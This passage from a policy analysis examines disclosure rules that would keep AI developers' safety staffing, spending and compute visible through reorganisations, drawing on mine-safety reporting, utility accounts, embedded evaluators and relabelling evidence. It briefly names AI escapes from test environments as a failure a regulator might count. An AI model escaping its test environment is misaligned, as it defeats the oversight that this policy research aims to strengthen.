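A cautious lawyer reading Brackwater's four sentences would probably keep "Safety is our top priority" and delete the 20% figure. The figure is more useful to investors, but it could cost the company millions, while the vague sentence carries little risk. After *Macquarie*, it is often even safer to say nothing.

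Research on other disclosures gives this worry mixed support. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) studied US states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies there published more earnings forecasts and longer discussions of their results, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had discouraged disclosure. But Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) found that companies published fewer forecasts when legal changes made securities class actions harder to bring. One explanation is that companies announce bad news early to avoid a later lawsuit. Neither study looked at safety claims, and the market rarely learns whether those were right, unlike earnings forecasts.

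Liability can also encourage disclosure. The Alphabet and Facebook rulings give developers a strong reason to disclose incidents that have already happened, and Anthropic disclosed such incidents in the document where a false statement carries the greatest legal risk. But the rulings affect only companies that warn about a risk, whether voluntarily or because they have to, and they give a developer no reason to publish how many people work on preventing it.

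A developer can reduce the legal risk of publishing a number by describing it precisely. Anthropic stated that safety took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July, and gave a rule for mixed projects. That statement is much easier to defend than an unexplained "20% of compute". Anthropic published the 6% figure in a post and not in its draft prospectus. Its reasons are not public, but the choice kept the figure outside the scope of Section 11.

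## Which reporting rules would keep safety work visible through a reorganisation?

Under existing rules, a developer's safety figures can disappear when its structure changes, and the threat of lawsuits discourages it from publishing them voluntarily. Lawmakers could require developers to publish them. Whether that would be worthwhile depends partly on whether companies behave differently once safety information appears in their financial reports. The most detailed evidence on this comes from mining.

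### Mine safety in securities filings

Item 4 of the 10-K, on mine safety, comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mainly about finance. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia added the requirement after the Upper Big Branch explosion. Companies that own US mines and file with the SEC must list severe safety violations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If inspectors issue an order over an imminent danger, a US company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days.

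Most of this mine-safety information was already public, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, has put its records online since 2000, typically within a day of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) could therefore isolate the effect of repeating public information in a financial report.

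The researchers compared 2,726 mines whose owners file with the SEC with 23,533 mines whose owners do not, using data from 2002 to 2013. They measured how each group changed after the law took effect and attributed the difference to the new reports. Violations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the second group. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a week fell by about 13% per hour worked. At coal mines, output per labour hour also fell by 7.1%, which they converted into extra labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue. Some summaries, including Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, give 0.9% as the fall in productivity.

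Several checks support the result. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and had responded in much the same way to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. Companies did not become more likely to sell their most dangerous mines to private owners. Minor violations, which don't have to appear in filings, also fell. This is evidence that inspectors weren't protecting companies by downgrading severe violations to minor ones.

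Investors may have supplied the pressure. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger, and by about 2% after its first such filing. Before the law, orders that appeared only on the agency's website had no measurable effect on prices. These estimates rest on about 200 filings and are less certain than the injury results. As a second example, Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that listed British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them.

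Differences between mining and AI limit the lesson. A government agency inspects every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, and it decides what counts as a violation. Mining injuries are also common enough to compare, averaging about 1.4 serious injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers at the mines in the study. An AI developer might go for years without a catastrophic incident whether its safeguards were good or poor, so investors would learn little from a count of zero. Lawmakers could ask for counts of smaller failures, such as escapes from test environments, but no agency inspects developers on a fixed schedule to find them.

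The mining rule still works after a reorganisation because it applies to each mine and has no materiality threshold. Berkshire Hathaway, mainly an insurance and investment group, has had to report on mines it owned through a chain of energy subsidiaries. It could not have removed them from its filings by redrawing its segments. A rule for AI developers would need to cover something equally fixed, such as an activity, a group of people or a computing job.

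### A safety line within research expense

The SEC or the FASB could require developers to state how much of their research and development expense went on safety work, whichever team did it. If Brackwater dissolved its safety team and spread the same people across ten research groups, it would still report the $400 million it spends on alignment research and pre-release testing. The rule would have to cover every expense line to capture the other $200 million of its safety budget.

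The main burden would be record-keeping, since staff who do both safety and other work would have to record how they split their time. US companies that claim the federal research tax credit already sort projects using a legal definition of research, so the task would not be entirely new to them.

A developer could publish its definition of safety work and recast earlier figures if the definition changed. The usual objection is that nobody can define safety work precisely enough to audit it, but accounting rules already allow similar judgements, such as how much of a building's cost belongs to research.

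An obvious way for companies to raise the number would be to adopt a broader definition. Standard-setters are also unlikely to act on their own. The FASB dropped research spending by segment from its list in 1997, and the SEC now wants less disclosure of items that are not financially material. Congress avoided this problem for mine safety by ordering the disclosure itself.

### A bridge between old and new figures

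A narrower rule would apply only when a developer moved or closed a safety team. The company would have to publish a statement, or bridge, that starts with the team's cost and headcount before the change and shows where both went. If Brackwater closed its 400-person team and announced that it was "integrating safety throughout the company", the bridge would have to show where the 400 positions and the team's spending went.

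| Brackwater's former safety team | People | Annual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 400 | 600 |
| Moved to Research, still doing safety work | 220 | 330 |
| Moved to Products, still doing safety work | 60 | 90 |
| Moved to other work | 60 | 90 |
| Left and not replaced | 60 | 90 |

Readers would learn that 280 of the 400 people were still doing safety work, so the announcement was mostly true but concealed a 30% cut. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, a table like this would have shown how much of the work continued. At Alphabet, a bridge would have replaced a newsletter's guess about what the Brain team cost.

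Under US GAAP, a company that changes its segments and cannot recast its earlier figures must normally report the current year on both the old and new basis. A new rule could extend this requirement to safety teams too small to be segments. It would cost little, because the finance department has to transfer the teams' budgets in a reorganisation anyway.

A bridge describes only a single moment. Brackwater could move all 400 people in December, publish a reassuring bridge and cut half of them in March. The rule could require the company to follow the group for two or three years, but resignations and new hires would gradually make the original group less meaningful. A bridge therefore works best alongside a regular total. Requiring a bridge could also discourage a developer from creating a named safety team.

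A company would find it harder to relabel people's work than a spending total. It might describe people as "still doing safety work" when they had mostly switched to product development, but those people would know whether it was true.

The same rule would reveal increases. Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A bridge would show which teams they left, and a follow-up a year later would show how many had gone back.

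### Fixed categories set by a regulator

US electric utilities keep their books under a Uniform System of Accounts written by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales. The system gives each activity a numbered account, so the cost of maintaining overhead distribution lines goes into the same account whichever department does the work. Large utilities publish the totals every year, and their annual reports also sort research by purpose, such as generation, transmission or the environment.

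A regulator could set numbered accounts for AI developers' spending on alignment research, testing before release, running classifiers and investigating misuse. Brackwater would then report its $300 million, $100 million, $150 million and $50 million on four separate lines, and merging teams would not change those figures.

Requiring developers to code every relevant cost to a second set of categories, as utilities do, would probably be the most expensive option. Utilities accept the burden partly because regulators use the figures to set the prices utilities may charge. No regulator sets the price of a chatbot subscription, so developers' figures would have fewer uses.

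Fixed categories also go out of date. FERC's separate accounts for wind and solar generation took effect only in 2025, long after utilities had begun building large wind farms. AI safety research changes much faster, and a list written in 2022 would probably have had no line for monitoring thousands of AI agents inside a company. The regulator could review the list every year and, whenever the list changed, require companies to report figures under both the old and new versions. It would also have to choose the categories carefully. FERC's account for injuries and damages includes accident-prevention training, but also insurance and compensation claims, so a utility could cut the training without the cut being visible in the total.

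In 2022 a FERC audit found that companies in the FirstEnergy utility group had wrongly recorded lobbying costs in ordinary operating accounts. Fixed definitions don't prevent relabelling, but they give auditors a standard to check against.

### Compute reports in securities filings

Developers could also report computing jobs instead of dollars. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose classify each job by purpose, so moving a safety team would not change its share of compute. They suggest that developers first publish the results as part of their frameworks under California's SB 53, then move them "as soon as possible" to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

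Dean and Larsen want a report about every two weeks, but companies file accounts quarterly. A developer could post the frequent reports online and put the quarterly average in its 10-Q. Investors would then see a lasting cut in safety compute within a few months.

Dean and Larsen expect the liability to prompt more internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not lying. The mining study suggests a similar effect, since every quarter top executives had to certify reports that included their companies' safety records.

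The logs could still be misleading. Dean and Larsen warn that executives might lie, that staff might deceive their own leaders, and that a company could manipulate the figures without lying outright, by running capability research on computers outside the logging system or classifying it as something else. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither, which would give a court a definite claim to test.

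Developers would object that the reports could show rivals when a large training run started. Averaging over a quarter would hide much of the timing, but it would also hide brief cuts to safety work. Moving the reports into securities filings would leave out OpenAI until it goes public, whereas SB 53 already covers it. Neither securities filings nor SB 53 reports would capture researchers' pay.

The report would need to cover all uses of compute, because compute for extra safety work can be taken from either customers or research into better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models both options. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time. In the main version of the model, using customers' compute early cut an assumed 75% chance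 of catastrophe to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. The distinction would also matter to investors, because taking compute from customers reduces revenue immediately.

### Outsiders inside the company

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly visit by an auditor, who can miss a change that a company makes and reverses between visits. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, could notice such a change as it happened.

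In October, Anthropic admitted six independent evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but normally cannot see customer data, privileged legal advice or details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

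These evaluators would very likely notice if a safety team disappeared, and they would be well placed to judge whether the staff the company counted as safety staff were doing safety work. But their task is to assess risk, and they have no duty to publish headcounts or budgets. Anthropic also regards details of its computing power as a trade secret, according to Clubic, so a figure for safety compute might be treated the same way.

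Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners report to a government agency, and their findings are mostly confidential by law. Under a close copy of the banking model, a regulator would therefore learn of a cut in safety work, but shareholders would not.

Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

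Evaluators' independence also varies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, for its work, and the two have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 US law similarly barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

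### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders could ask for the information through SEC Rule 14a-8, which lets them put a proposal on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. Under the SEC's 2020 thresholds, they must have held shares worth at least $25,000 for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. A proposal could ask a developer to publish its safety staffing and spending each year on a consistent basis, and to reconcile the old and new figures after any reorganisation.

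Shareholders could propose that a company report on its safety work, which would cost the company little, but their votes are usually advisory and the board can ignore them. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI. That was high for a proposal that management opposed, but it still failed. At SpaceX, Musk could defeat any proposal alone. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in its IPO will not have held them for the required year until November 2027, so most could not bring a proposal before the 2028 meeting.

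The SEC's rule on shareholder proposals may change. In 2025 SEC chair Paul Atkins questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to make non-binding proposals. If a proposal for a safety report succeeded, the company would normally write the report and choose the definitions, so the proposal would have to rule out the most flattering ones.

### Relabelling to meet a target

A company has some reason to inflate any published safety figure, but much more reason if the law sets a minimum. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring developers to devote a fixed share of their compute to safety research, eventually perhaps 25%. Brackwater could meet a 20% minimum for research compute without running any new experiments, by switching from its narrow count of 7.5% to its broad count of 22%.

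Evidence from tax policy suggests that companies relabel other expenses to meet spending targets. China cut the income tax rate from 25% to 15% for companies in a high-technology programme that required them to spend a minimum share of sales on research. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues (2021) found that many companies reported research spending just above the minimum, and that their other administrative costs dropped at the same point. They estimated that about 24% of the reported research spending was relabelled expenses. Most of the reported spending was therefore real, which suggests that a target for safety work could increase that work while also exaggerating it.

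AI Futures Project proposes that developers publish the results of everything they run on compute reserved for safety research, and nearly all the code, instead of asking auditors to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute to improve its own models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with competitors. AI Futures Project acknowledges that developers might keep their newest code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaks, making the research less relevant. It therefore suggests reserving about 5% of compute at first, so that little would be lost if companies wasted it all, and raising the minimum if the results were good.

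In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless safety work also makes AI models more capable. In that case, a developer could meet the target honestly and still speed up the progress that regulators wanted to slow.

Without a target, developers could instead face pressure to understate their safety work. Investors who judge Anthropic by its revenue per dollar of compute might prefer a small safety figure, and a developer that wanted to look efficient could use the narrow definition. The mining rule avoids both problems because government inspectors record the violations and the company only reports what they recorded.

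Written duties can also produce compliance in form only. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that a determined company could easily game a required risk report. It notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and regards the policy as the real framework and the SB 53 document as the version for the law.

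### Support and opposition

The developers' own proposals mostly concern testing and control. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws, which it has supported, are no longer sufficient by themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a pace of development tied to progress on safeguards. None of them requires developers to publish what safety work costs or how many people do it, though evaluators could see both. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules.

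OpenAI's representatives also told reporters that labs need independent auditors if the government will not regulate, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Experts the agency interviewed suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

Some researchers want broader disclosure. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks and say which measures address each one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants Congress to require transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated AI research. It also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse, and favours measures that would be worth having even if the risks proved small. A bridge would meet that standard more easily than a full set of regulated accounts.

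Opponents distrust the developers' motives. Dan Ives, a technology investor quoted in Parkiet's *Anthropic ostrzega, że sztuczna inteligencja zagraża ludzkości*, sees a degree of regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Reporting duties can favour established companies because the fixed costs weigh most on small rivals. The state AI laws reduce this problem by placing most duties only on large developers. Other critics think disclosure is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

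Developers could adopt a common reporting format without waiting for a law, but would have to be careful about competition rules. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint commitment to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections are only partial. Publishing figures in the same format would carry much less legal risk than agreeing on a minimum safety share or exchanging confidential compute plans. If Congress or a regulator set the rule, the developers would not need an agreement.

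Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to respond coolly to them. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax. A narrow disclosure duty might not need its own bill, since Rockefeller's mine safety rule became law as one section of a much larger banking act.
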